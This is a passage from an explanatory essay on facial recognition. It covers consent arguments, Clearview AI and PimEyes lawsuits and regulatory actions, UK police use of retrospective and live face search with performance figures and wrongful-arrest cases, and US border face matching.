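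They build on the work of Nancy Kim, another law professor, who sets three conditions for consent. A person has to express it, give it voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to. The more an activity threatens someone's autonomy, the more fully the consent has to meet the last two conditions. In *What Does It Mean to Consent?*, Kim calls consent "defective" when a person has expressed it but it isn't voluntary or informed enough, and says a regulator or court should then set the terms. Kim also asks whether the activity's social benefits outweigh its social harms.

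Selinger and Hartzog's argument runs roughly like this:

1. The more an activity threatens people's autonomy, the more freely and knowingly they must agree to it.
2. Facial surveillance threatens autonomy seriously, and its risks to any one person are "impossibly opaque".
3. So when people agree to it, their consent is defective.
4. Even valid consent would cover only the interests of the person who gave it, whereas facial surveillance also damages interests that people share.
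5. So consent can't justify facial surveillance.

The claim about opaque risks is convincing for open-ended surveillance. When Ana signs up at the concert hall, she can't foresee that a guard will search her template after a fight, that the hall will change its provider, or that somebody will steal the gallery. But the risks are opaque partly because organisations choose not to limit how they keep and use templates. If Ana's bank compares two pictures once, deletes the template within a day and may not use it for anything else, she can understand the arrangement about as well as most of her contracts with the bank.

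Selinger and Hartzog are sceptical of consent even for verification, where their argument seems weakest. Ana can know what the bank will do and can visit a branch instead, so her consent can satisfy all three of Kim's conditions.

The shared interest they mean is *obscurity*, the protection people get from being hard to find or recognise in a crowd. Hartzog compares it to a needle in a haystack. According to Northeastern University's *How can we protect our privacy in the era of facial recognition?*, each person who accepts facial recognition makes the haystack smaller, until even those who refused can be identified by elimination. Suppose 19 of the 20 people who work on an office floor have enrolled. When the system doesn't recognise one of them, everybody knows it must be the twentieth.

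Elimination works in an office because the employer already has a list of the people who should be there. In a busy street, anyone could be walking past, so an unknown face stays unknown even if most of the town has enrolled. Members' consent also harms non-members more generally, by giving the hall a reason to install a camera that scans Bea too. This harm doesn't depend on elimination, and it supports the claim that Ana's consent can't settle the matter for everyone.

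The benefit may still outweigh the harm in some cases. Selinger and Hartzog call the conflict between individual permission and shared interests "irresolvable", but under Kim's framework, weighing social harms against benefits requires empirical data. The New Zealand trial provides some of the data on benefits. Nobody measured how much obscurity the shoppers lost, and it is unclear how to measure it.

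How much these people lose depends partly on what data the operator keeps. In *To be a face in the crowd*, the philosopher Kaplan (2023) defends a right to obscurity, arguing that facial recognition ends the anonymity of video and lets operators combine the data into detailed psychological profiles. A shop that deletes unmatched faces within milliseconds can't build such profiles of ordinary customers. But it could start building them by keeping the data longer, and customers wouldn't notice the change.

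### Would signs, opt-outs or a necessity test be enough?

Walking into a shop after seeing a sign about facial recognition isn't consent to a scan, though a shop might argue that it is. In the New Zealand trial, which the regulator had helped to design, only 67% of the customers surveyed knew that their store was using facial recognition. Even those who know may have nowhere else to go. Sagen points out that two companies dominate the country's grocery trade, so people in many towns have no real choice of supermarket. A sign is still useful, because customers who know about the cameras can complain about a mistake.

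Opt-outs have worked poorly even for people with accounts. Nearly a year and a half after Facebook introduced a setting to turn off face recognition, Consumer Reports found that some users still didn't have it (Hartzog, *Why You Can’t Really Consent to Facebook’s Facial Recognition*). In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and ordered it to get users' express consent. The company then left the feature off for new users unless they opted in.

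Opting out of face recognition can defeat itself. If Bea tells a supermarket not to scan her, its system must recognise her on her next visit in order to exclude her. The shop would have to store her face template and compare every visitor with it, so the people who objected most would end up in a permanent gallery. An opt-in has the same difficulty, since the system must scan everyone to find those who agreed. Both can work if people signal their choice in some other way, such as by using a particular door or showing a card, but a thief could also avoid being scanned that way.

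Under a strict necessity test, a regulator or court does not rely on consent. It asks whether the problem is serious, whether something less intrusive would solve it, and whether safeguards limit the harm. This is a better answer to Selinger and Hartzog than signs or opt-outs, because it is consistent with their main point and does not depend on claiming that shoppers have agreed to anything. The Bunnings ruling and the New Zealand inquiry both took roughly this approach.

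But a test's strictness depends on the evidence required to pass it. Surveys in New Zealand found that 79% of adults would accept facial recognition in shops even if it reduced harm by less than 1%, and that most people preferred more security staff in principle. According to Sagen, the trial can't show whether a less intrusive measure would have worked as well. A strict regulator could have required Foodstuffs to put extra guards in some of the comparison stores before making the cameras permanent.

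Approving one use of facial recognition may also lead to more. Hartzog argues in *Normalizing Facial Recognition Technology and The End of Obscurity* that even harmless-looking uses get people used to the technology, that current laws make mass surveillance nearly inevitable, and that only a ban would be enough. New Zealand provides a small example of this spread. In October 2025 Foodstuffs South Island, a sister company, began its own trial in three Christchurch supermarkets and cited the North Island results to justify it, according to Biometric Update's *Foodstuffs releases privacy assessment for FRT trial in NZ grocery stores*. This is far from mass surveillance, but the new trial manages its watchlist centrally, while the North Island stores kept theirs separate.

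## Can public photographs be turned into a face search engine?

A company can copy photographs from the web, build a gallery of the people in them, and sell searches of it to others. Unlike the people on a supermarket's watchlist, who have caused trouble in its stores, the people in this gallery may never have dealt with the company. The two best-known companies that sell such searches are Clearview AI, which sells to government agencies, and PimEyes, which sells to anyone.

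### From a holiday picture to a search result

Suppose Ana posts a holiday photograph on a public page, with her name in the caption and Bea standing behind her. Clearview collects pictures by *scraping*, which means running programs called crawlers that go from page to page and copy what they find. If a crawler finds Ana's photograph, Clearview saves it with other data, such as the page's address, and makes a template of each face, including Bea's. A customer who uploads a picture of a face receives a report with the most similar images, according to the British tribunal decision *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (Williams, Church and Butler, 2025).

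If a detective uploads a frame of Bea from a street camera, the report may include Ana's holiday picture and a link to her page. The caption names Ana but not Bea, and the detective can ask Ana who her friend is.

Hamilton (2026) explains in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation*, a Seventh Circuit ruling, that a search can also reveal someone's relationships, politics or religion, depending on the pages it finds. Lacsina writes in *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* that Clearview has also been testing a tool that starts from a match and looks for possible addresses, employers, aliases and social media accounts.

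PimEyes works in much the same way, but it isn't restricted to police or other officials. The table uses PimEyes's own figures and recent published figures for Clearview.

| | Clearview AI | PimEyes |
|---|---|---|
| Images | more than 60 billion | more than 10 billion |
| Who can search | government agencies and their contractors | anyone |
| What comes back | similar faces, with links to the pages | similar faces, with links to the pages |

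Clearview's database had more than 10 billion images in May 2022 and over 30 billion a year later, and it passed 60 billion by May 2025. At 2 kilobytes per template, 60 billion templates would take up about 120 terabytes, which fits on half a dozen large hard drives.

In a gallery this big, even a false match rate of one in a billion would produce about 60 false matches per search.

In Germany, PimEyes charges €32.90 a month for up to 75 searches a day, according to the netzpolitik.org article *Ein Verbot, das niemand durchsetzt* (Köver, 2026). It also sells a plan with unlimited searches and up to 500 alerts, which tell the customer when new pictures of a face appear online. Its terms ask customers to search only for themselves or people who have consented, but CPO Magazine reports that the company doesn't check. A stalker could therefore set an alert for Bea.

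PimEyes says it doesn't serve Illinois. The Cook County State's Attorney (2024), the county prosecutor's office in Chicago, reports that it tried PimEyes in April 2023 from a computer and a phone in the state and found pictures of four Illinois residents, one of them a private citizen.

### Does posting a picture give permission?

Companies that build these search engines argue first that the photographs are already public. The plaintiffs in the main American lawsuit accused Clearview of copying and analysing pictures that anyone could view, not of hacking. A detective could legally browse the same pages looking for a face. In the United States, Clearview has also argued that the constitutional right to free speech protects collecting and analysing public information.

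Both companies also point to benefits. The trial judge in that lawsuit noted that Clearview's database had helped solve crimes and clear wrongly accused people. PimEyes presents itself as a privacy tool that people can use to find pictures of themselves and ask websites to remove them.

Critics reply that making a template is a new act, and that posting a photograph doesn't give permission for it. The GDPR supports them by distinguishing a photograph from the template made from it. *60 miliard tváří*, a Czech article by Vlačihová on the two companies, reports that in November 2021 France's data protection regulator found that people who appear in online pictures don't reasonably expect a company to build a face recognition system for police from them.

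The companies' best argument under the GDPR is probably the exception for sensitive data that a person has "manifestly made public". But Ana published only a photograph, and nobody could find her by her face until Clearview made a template from it. The exception fits Bea even less well, because she didn't publish the photograph herself.

The free-speech argument is stronger against a law that stops people from viewing or discussing a public picture than against one that requires a company to get consent before measuring the faces in it. The argument that face search helps solve crimes doesn't depend on consent. It may justify searches in serious investigations, but it does little to justify a service open to any paying customer.

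### Clearview loses its private customers

Clearview's early customers included private companies such as the department store Macy's. The plaintiffs in the class action say the company once gave political allies, including members of Congress, access.

In May 2020 the ACLU and several other groups, including some that help survivors of domestic violence, sued Clearview under BIPA for making templates without consent. They settled two years later, on terms described in the ACLU's *In Big Win, Settlement Ensures Clearview AI Complies With Groundbreaking Illinois Biometric*. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies or individuals anywhere in the country access to the database, apart from narrow exceptions in BIPA. It also bars Clearview for five years from serving anyone in Illinois except federal agencies, so state and local police there lost access. Clearview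 had to stop giving police officers free trial accounts without their employers' knowledge.

Illinois residents can opt out of the search results, but they have to send Clearview a photograph first. The company may use the photograph only to block them from the results.

The settlement's five-year terms expire in 2027, but its ban on private customers is permanent. It didn't require Clearview to delete its database or stop serving government agencies elsewhere. One current customer is the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs. Kimery (2026) reports in *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* that the bureau was using Clearview months before it published a notice seeking six accounts for missing-person investigations.

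### 23% of the company as compensation

Other people in the database sued for money, and the courts combined eleven lawsuits before one federal judge in Illinois. The retired judge who mediated said Clearview could not have paid "any judgment in the tens, never mind the hundreds, of millions", so the two sides agreed on a payment equivalent to a 23% stake in the company.

The people in the database would receive the money if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. A court-appointed official could instead sell their claim to an investor or, until the end of September 2027, demand 17% of the revenue Clearview had earned since the court's final approval.

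The stake was worth $51.75 million, based on a January 2024 valuation of about $225 million. Under the settlement, people in Illinois would get ten shares each, people in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. If 100 million people split the stake equally instead, each would get about 52 cents before lawyers' fees.

Two people from the one-share group, Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, appealed. They objected that the deal would not stop Clearview's practices and that victims would earn more if the company invaded more people's privacy.

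On 13 July 2026 the Seventh Circuit threw out the trial judge's approval of the settlement, but mainly for a different reason. Everyone who had agreed to the deal on behalf of the class lived in one of the four favoured states. Nobody had negotiated only for the rest of the country, so the judges couldn't tell whether a ten-to-one ratio was fair. They also noted that all eight original representatives had refused the deal and that the lead lawyers had then replaced them.

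The judges saw no inherent problem with settling for a stake in the company. The stake's value was uncertain, but the likely alternative was bankruptcy, which might have left people with nothing. They also held that a fair settlement didn't have to require Clearview to change its practices. Only Illinois residents had claims under BIPA, and the ACLU settlement already restricted Clearview on their behalf. The nationwide claim, that Clearview had unfairly enriched itself, was speculative. Hamilton added that the objectors hadn't identified any statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violate, and left the wider question to legislators.

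The two sides can now negotiate a new deal on different terms. Weissman and Claypool are right that a stake gives people an interest in Clearview's growth. But bankruptcy might not have ended the searches either, because the database would probably have been the most valuable thing creditors could sell.

### European fines that Clearview has not paid

European regulators had a clearer law to apply. Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. Vlačihová puts the total fines across Europe at €107 million, including a British fine of £7.5 million. Clearview has not paid, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy organisation quoted in The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025).

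Clearview has no office in the EU, so the Italian regulator can't easily seize its money. The company also hasn't appointed the EU representative that the GDPR requires. Regulators therefore have trouble even delivering their decisions to it, and the Greek regulator failed to do so.

Some orders against Clearview would have changed little even if the company had obeyed them. Austria's regulator found several violations in May 2023 but told Clearview to erase only the complainant's data, according to *Decision by the Austrian SA against Clearview AI* (2023), a summary from the European Data Protection Board.

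In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers in Austria, where some violations of data protection law are crimes. Noyb says that if prosecutors take up the case and win, executives could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe.

### Does collecting pictures count as monitoring people?

In May 2022 the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, fined Clearview and ordered it to stop collecting UK residents' data and delete what it had. The UK GDPR covers a company outside the country if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. But a lower tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no power to issue the fine or the order, because Clearview worked only for foreign police and security agencies.

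The Upper Tribunal reversed that decision on 6 October 2025. The three judges held that a company can monitor people without anyone watching them, by automatically collecting, sorting and storing data that someone else may later use to profile them. According to a law firm's summary, Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026), the judges compared this with CCTV, which monitors people from the moment it starts recording, even if nobody views the footage. They also considered what the pictures show, such as people drinking, smoking or attending a sports match.

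The judges also ruled that the law would cover Clearview even if only its customers did the monitoring, because Clearview's work relates to that monitoring. Having foreign governments as customers doesn't exempt Clearview, since the exemption is for activities that states have reserved for themselves and Clearview is a private company.

Clearview's templates let a customer gather pictures of the same person from different years and places, even if nobody ever wrote her name beside them. That is much closer to following a person than ordinary image search is, so Clearview is a fairly easy case under this definition of monitoring. The definition may be harder to apply to other companies. It is arguably very broad, since an ordinary image search engine also stores pictures of people drinking.

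The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether Clearview had broken the law, but Clearview appealed before that happened. The Court of Appeal heard the appeal from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not published a ruling by early December.

*Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports Clearview's arguments that it doesn't monitor behaviour and that a deletion order could end its business. The claim about deletion is plausible because a face doesn't show where the person lives, so Clearview might have to delete many other people's pictures to be sure of removing everyone in Britain.

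Clearview also argues that work for foreign governments falls outside the law. Privacy International, a charity supporting the ICO in the case, says this argument matters only if the court first accepts that Clearview itself doesn't monitor anyone (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*).

### The EU's ban on scraping faces

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(e) of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that create or expand face recognition databases through "untargeted scraping" of facial images from the internet or CCTV footage. The ban applies even to companies that sell only to the police.

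The AI Act's ban covers only untargeted scraping, so an investigator may still collect online pictures of a particular suspect. It applies to creating or expanding a database, and it is less clear whether it stops anyone from searching an old one. It doesn't apply to galleries of passport or custody photographs, which come from neither the internet nor CCTV. The Act also exempts systems used only for national security.

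The Act applies to systems sold or used in the EU, and to systems whose results are used there. It therefore probably doesn't stop Clearview from scraping Europeans' pictures for American police. The GDPR may cover this case, because it can protect people in Europe wherever the customer is.

PimEyes seems to do almost exactly what the ban prohibits. It sells to people in Germany, and it advertises more than 50 million updates a day to its index, so its database is still growing. But Germany had no agency to enforce the ban until the summer of 2026, when it appointed the Bundesnetzagentur, its network regulator. By October the agency had received one complaint about PimEyes, and it told Köver that it doesn't comment on planned or current proceedings.

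The German government plans to let police search the web by face for suspects and witnesses, and to let the migration office identify foreigners who have no valid passport the same way, according to AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that campaigns on automated decisions. Biometric Update's *German govt retries pitch to let police use facial recognition* reports that critics fear the authorities would hire Clearview or PimEyes. The fear is reasonable, because making new templates of billions of pictures for every search would be far too slow. The police would probably need a stored database, and it is hard to see how anyone could build one without untargeted scraping.

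### Why the searches continue

The ACLU's lawsuit is the only legal action that clearly changed whom Clearview serves. Clearview has its headquarters in New York, so it can't ignore an American court as easily as it can ignore an Italian regulator. But BIPA exempts work for state and local agencies, and Congress has not passed a national equivalent, so American law does little to restrict Clearview's main business.

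PimEyes is harder to locate. At various times it has claimed to be in Poland, the Seychelles, Belize and Dubai. Matthias Marx, a spokesperson for the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, complained about it to Hamburg's data protection regulator in July 2020. The regulator closed the case in November 2025 because it doubted that it could enforce any order, according to kantorkel's post on the club's website, *No tolerance for biometric mass surveillance* (2026). The regulator considered PimEyes unlawful but only sent the company an "information letter", according to noyb's *No action taken against PimEyes*.

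Marx sued the regulator in April 2026 with support from noyb and the club. They want the regulator to consider freezing PimEyes' money in Europe, ordering its service providers to delete data, or acting against its Georgian managing director. These measures seem more promising than another fine because they don't depend on the company's cooperation. They may still fail if PimEyes keeps its money and computers outside Europe, but the regulator spent five years on the complaint without trying any of them.

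Shutting down PimEyes would leave its competitors operating. *How 9 facial recognition services handle images, disclose ownership, and more* (Silverman, 2025) examined nine face search websites, including PimEyes. Some would not disclose who owned them, and one was based in Iran.

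## How do police use face search, and what has it achieved?

Police can search for faces without Clearview or PimEyes because they hold photographs of people they have arrested. *Police use of facial recognition*, a Home Office guide, describes three uses in England and Wales. In *retrospective facial recognition*, officers search a database with a face from a stored image, usually after a crime. In *live facial recognition*, software compares the faces of people passing a camera with a watchlist in real time. In *operator-initiated facial recognition*, an officer uses a phone to photograph someone they have stopped and check who they are, though there is no national system for this yet.

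### From a security camera to an arrest

Suppose a security camera films somebody stealing a wallet in the bar of an English concert hall. Suppose also that a woman named Bea was at home that evening, but police once arrested her by mistake and her custody photograph is still in the Police National Database.

A detective picks a clear frame from the video and requests a search. The software returns the custody photographs that look most like the thief, including Bea's. A trained operator compares each photograph with the frame and can reject them all. If the operator thinks Bea matches, the result goes to the investigating officer, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science research office. The match shows only that Bea looks like the thief, so the officer should then look for other evidence, such as a ticket in her name or a witness who knows her.

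British police ran more than 85,000 retrospective face searches in 2022, according to Liberty Investigates' *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases*, and more than 250,000 in 2024. The police inspectorate recommended that forces search the available databases before closing any investigation, Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reported.

The results of the searches are much harder to find out. When Liberty Investigates asked the Metropolitan Police (the Met), London's main force, how many arrests the searches had led to, it had no figures available. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* reports that 4,006 searches by Police Scotland produced 81 matches or leads, about 2%. Of these, 57 came from the Police National Database and 24 from a database of child abuse images.

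Many offenders have never had a custody photograph taken, so a low rate doesn't mean that the software failed. A search also takes little effort, so a 2% rate may well be worthwhile. But the 81 leads didn't necessarily result in convictions, and some may have pointed to the wrong person.

Retrospective searches attract less attention than cameras in the street, but police seem to manage them less carefully. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*, the ICO found in its 2026 audits that forces complied with the rules better in live recognition than in retrospective searches. It told forces to make sure that the images they use in these searches come from appropriate sources and to delete them on time.

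### The arrest of Robert Williams

The best-known wrongful arrest after a face search is that of Robert Williams. In October 2018 a man in a baseball cap stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a shop in Detroit. The Michigan State Police searched with a dim frame from the shop's security video. Their gallery included driving-licence photographs, and the one from Williams's expired licence came ninth on the list of candidates. The examiner chose him over the eight people the software had ranked higher.

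The examiner's report warned that the match was only a lead, not grounds for an arrest. A Detroit detective then showed a security contractor a line-up of Williams's photograph and five others. She picked Williams, though she had seen the thief only in the same video.

In January 2020 officers arrested Williams outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

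The software made an ordinary mistake, since a face search is supposed to return people who look alike. The examiner did not catch it, and the detective treated the line-up as confirmation. Nobody asked Williams where he had been on the day of the theft until after his arrest.

### Why a line-up can't confirm a face search

A photo line-up is useful when an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other five people do. A witness who is guessing will then pick the suspect about one time in six. A face search violates this condition by selecting the suspect, from perhaps millions of people, for looking like the culprit. If Bea's photograph appears beside those of five women chosen by a detective, the wallet's owner will probably pick Bea, even if he remembers the thief well.

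The detective may then believe that two independent pieces of evidence point to Bea, when both depend on the same resemblance. In Williams's case the line-up was even weaker evidence, because the contractor was comparing him with the same video the police had used for their search.

Police could have caught the errors in several other American cases with simple checks.

| Arrest | What followed the search | What pointed to a mistake |
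|---|---|---|
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, 2019 | A witness picked him from a photo line-up | He had tattooed arms, unlike the man in the video |
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey, 2019 | Police obtained an arrest warrant | He had been sending money from an office about 30 miles away |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, 2023 | The victim picked her old police photograph from a line-up | She was eight months pregnant |

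The Federation of American Scientists had counted nine such arrests in the United States by March 2026. The true number is probably higher, because people can't complain about a search that nobody told them about.

Detroit's police chief blamed Woodruff's arrest on poor detective work, not on the software. He had a point, since a competent detective could have cleared all four people. But face search makes poor detective work more dangerous, because it leads detectives to innocent people who resemble the suspect.

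### What Detroit agreed to change

Williams sued with the help of the ACLU. In June 2024 Detroit agreed to pay him $300,000 and to change its rules.

Under an agreement that a federal court can enforce for four years, Detroit's police may no longer arrest anyone because of a face search alone, or because of a search followed directly by a photo line-up. They may put a candidate from a search into a line-up only if independent evidence links that person to the crime. The department must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher error rates for people of colour, and review every case since 2017 in which it used a face search to obtain an arrest warrant.

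Under these rules, the detective could not have shown Williams's photograph to the contractor, because he had no other evidence against Williams. The rules address the right step, but they apply to only one police department. They also depend on detectives to judge honestly what counts as independent evidence.

### From watchlist to stop

Before a live deployment, police draw up a watchlist of the people they are looking for. In Croydon, in south London, the Met compiled each list no more than 24 hours in advance and deleted it immediately afterwards. Essex Police compare live face search to an officer standing in a busy high street with pictures of 1,000 wanted people and trying to spot them. The purpose is the same, but no officer could check tens of thousands of faces in an afternoon.

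If Ana walks past the camera and her face matches nobody on the list, the software deletes her template straight away. If it matches someone, the software alerts nearby officers, who compare the two pictures and decide whether to stop her. If they stop her, they can ask for her name and check her identity before they arrest her or let her go.

Ana is standing in front of the officers, so she can clear up a mistake within minutes. Williams learned of the mistake in his case only when police came to arrest him, more than a year after the theft.

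### What three million scans produced

British police have greatly expanded their use of live facial recognition. They deployed it 613 times in the ten years to late September 2025, and 76% of those deployments were in 2024 and 2025 (Jacques, 2025, *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*). Thirteen of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using it by March 2026. Cambridgeshire police have since scanned 56,000 faces in their first operations (Elworthy, 2026, *Police scan 56,000 faces using facial recognition in Peterborough*).

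| Deployments | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, September 2024 to September 2025 | over 3 million | 10 | 962 | about 3,100 |
| Croydon, October 2025 to March 2026 | over 470,000 | 1 | 173 | about 2,700 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | no figure | 117 | about 18,800 |
| Norwich, 21 November 2026 | over 7,000 | 0 | 0 | none |

The Essex figures come from Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026). All these totals count faces, not people, so a commuter who passes the same camera every day adds to the total each time.

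In the London year, the software raised 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false. That is about one false alert for every 300,000 faces, a much lower rate than the National Physical Laboratory expects from the Corsight software it tested. There were 12 false alerts in the calendar year 2025, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition*. The force also says that no false alert from live recognition has ever led to an arrest.

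The figures don't include misses. If a wanted man walks past and the software fails to recognise him, nobody finds out, so only tests with volunteers can measure how often this happens.

More than a quarter of the 962 arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls, including suspected rapists, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). By then the Met had arrested more than 1,400 people in this way, of whom over 1,000 had been charged or cautioned. These are substantial results, especially for victims who had waited years for an arrest.

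But about 1,100 of the correct alerts in London led to no arrest, assuming each arrest followed one alert. Watchlists also include people who are not wanted for a crime but must obey court orders or other restrictions. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival, police used the software to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven for breaking their conditions, according to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026). The software had apparently recognised the other 79 correctly, but police found no reason to arrest them. Those stops could be seen as useful supervision or as harassment, depending partly on the offenders' conditions, such as whether they had to stay away from children.

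### Did the cameras reduce crime in Croydon?

The Metropolitan Police usually mounts its facial recognition cameras on vans. In Croydon, it fixed them to lampposts and other street furniture at two ends of the high street and monitored them remotely. It switched the cameras on only when officers were present. Over six months, it ran 24 operations and made 173 arrests, one every 35 minutes of operation, according to its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. That account doesn't give the number of officers involved, so readers can't compare the arrest rate with what the same officers would have achieved on ordinary patrols.

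The Met also reported that crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same months a year earlier, and that violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Comparing the same months removes the effect of the seasons, but several factors other than face search could still explain the falls.

Crime may have fallen across London for other reasons. If, for example, it fell by 8% in similar town centres without the cameras, the cameras could account for only about 2.5 percentage points of Croydon's fall. The Met also chose Croydon because it was a crime hotspot, and places with unusually high crime in one year often have less the next, whatever the police do. Each operation also brought extra officers to the high street, and their presence may have deterred crime even without the software.

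The Met also used facial recognition in Croydon during the earlier year. It picked Croydon partly because previous deployments there had succeeded, and Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* describes it as one of the most targeted areas in London. Comparing the two years is therefore closer to comparing fixed cameras with camera vans than to measuring the effect of introducing facial recognition.

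At one arrest every 35 minutes, 173 arrests would take about 100 of the roughly 4,400 hours in the six months, so the cameras were off about 98% of the time. They could still have reduced crime by leading to the arrest of frequent offenders or by making people afraid of being recognised at any hour. The Met says 61% of the offences linked to the arrests took place in Croydon, which is consistent with the cameras catching local offenders. But that figure doesn't show how many more crimes those people would have committed.

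The fall in crime also shrank over time. After three months, the Met reported a 12% fall, according to HSToday's *12% Crime Reduction Following New Live Facial Recognition Pilot in UK*. If crime was spread evenly over the earlier year, the fall in the second three months was about 9%.

A better test would take, say, 40 similar hotspots, choose 20 at random for cameras and send the same number of officers to each hotspot. The New Zealand supermarket trial planned a comparison with other stores, but problems with the data weakened it. According to Statewatch, the Met has not published its full evaluation of Croydon, so outsiders can't check whether the evaluation included such a comparison.

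### A day without a match

On 21 November 2026, police in Norwich scanned more than 7,000 faces and found nobody on their watchlist, according to Crow's Nest's *Norwich police used live facial recognition* (2026), a newsletter that cites the Norwich Evening News. Officers on patrol that night made arrests during disturbances, as Greatest Hits Radio's *Live Facial Recognition technology deployed in Norwich police operation* reported, but not because of a match. Counting every arrest during a deployment as a success for the software would therefore overstate what it achieved here.

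Police had already used face recognition in Norwich on 22 March, when a team with two vans scanned more than 50,000 faces in three and a half hours and found two matches, according to *50,000 faces scanned in facial recognition technology trial in Norwich* (Rimmer, 2026). At that rate, a deployment that scans 7,000 faces should find no matches about three times out of four, whereas at London's rate it would raise about five alerts.

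The inspector in charge in November said the cameras had generated a lot of positive engagement with the public. That may be true, but officers could also talk to shoppers without scanning their faces, so the case for live recognition in a city like Norwich probably depends on the rare days when it finds someone dangerous.

### Who gets scanned, and who gets stopped

The Met's system wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025, and eight of them were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. Police did not stop four of the ten.

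Chance is an unlikely explanation, even with only ten false alerts. If 30% of the passers-by had been Black and everyone had faced the same risk, eight or more of the ten would have fallen on Black people about once in 600 such years. If half of the passers-by had been Black, it would still have happened only about once in 18 such years. The software may make more mistakes with Black faces, or the watchlists may have contained more Black people. The Met could help settle which explanation is right by publishing the ethnic make-up of its watchlists alongside the alerts.

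Essex Police paused their use of live facial recognition after identifying possible problems with accuracy and bias, according to the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026).

Even perfectly accurate software would affect some groups more than others, because of where police put the cameras. The Metropolitan Police sends them to high-crime areas and now plans to use them in hotspots across the West End, London's centre for shopping and nightlife, according to its *Met Commissioner to announce plans to introduce LFR into crime hotspots*. People who live or work near a hotspot are scanned repeatedly, however law-abiding they are. They are also more likely than other Londoners to become victims of crime, so they may have the most to gain from the cameras.

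Hotspot maps partly reflect where police have looked for crime before. If cameras lead to more arrests in an area, and police count those arrests as a reason to return, police will keep scanning the same residents. Choosing places by victims' reports instead of arrests would reduce this problem.

### The argument over live recognition

The police say that live recognition finds dangerous people whom officers would otherwise miss, and that almost everyone else walks past without noticing any effect. For example, ordinary policing had failed for more than 20 years to find the 36-year-old woman arrested in Croydon over an assault in 2004. The Met's commissioner, Mark Rowley, says that about 80% of Londoners support the technology.

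Big Brother Watch (2025), a British civil liberties group, replies that police face recognition is a "mass surveillance tool" that could make London feel like an "open prison". It also denies that police mainly use the cameras to find serious criminals. In the United States, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, argues more broadly that the technology is too dangerous even when fully accurate.

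London's low number of false alerts is a good answer to people who object only to errors, but not to Big Brother Watch or Guariglia, whose main worry is the power to recognise anyone in a crowd. In May 2026 the Met used live recognition at a protest for the first time, according to Statewatch. Counts of false alerts don't include people who are wanted for nothing but might reasonably stay away from a demonstration because they expect the police to scan their faces there.

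Big Brother Watch and the government both want clearer law on police use of facial recognition. In its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026), Big Brother Watch complains that the technology has spread without specific legislation, which the government has now promised.

Gikay (2026), an academic at Brunel University, opposes bans and pauses because they would stop police from gathering the evidence that good regulation needs. This is a strong argument for trials, but only for trials that can produce such evidence. Six months of scanning in Croydon showed that the cameras can find wanted people. No comparison with similar places has been published, so it is unclear whether the cameras made the high street safer.

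## How does identity checking become mass identification?

British police use cameras to look for people on a watchlist. To identify any person on camera, an operator needs a gallery of photos that includes nearly everyone. Many governments already have one, because they photograph people for passports and visas. In the United States, immigration agents now search such a gallery from their phones, using a system that the government built to check travellers at the border.

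### At the departure gate

Suppose Ana, an American citizen, is flying from Chicago to London. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) checks passengers with its Traveler Verification Service. Before the flight, CBP uses the airline's passenger list to assemble a small gallery of photographs the government already holds of those passengers, such as passport and visa pictures. A camera at the gate then photographs Ana, and the software searches the gallery for her.

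When U.S. Customs and Border Protection compares a traveler's face at the gate with photos of the flight's passengers, it is performing identification, but this is nearly as safe as verification because the agency knows who should be there. If the flight has 300 passengers and the software has a false match rate of one in a million per comparison, it would mistake a stranger for one of them about once in 3,300 searches.

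Ana could also refuse. US citizens could decline to be photographed, according to *Illinois v Trump Administration* (2026), a court complaint by the State of Illinois. If they agreed, CBP kept the photograph only until it had confirmed their identity. It could keep other people's photographs for up to 15 years, according to *FOIA Cases*, a page by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group.

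EPIC urged CBP to suspend face recognition or at least to use only one-to-one comparison. Under the second option, the camera could have compared Ana's face with her passport photo, and CBP would not have needed a searchable gallery for this purpose. Such a system could have done little to identify a stranger without papers.

### In the street

CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) are both part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Their agents have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify since May 2025, according to FedScoop, a news site about government technology.

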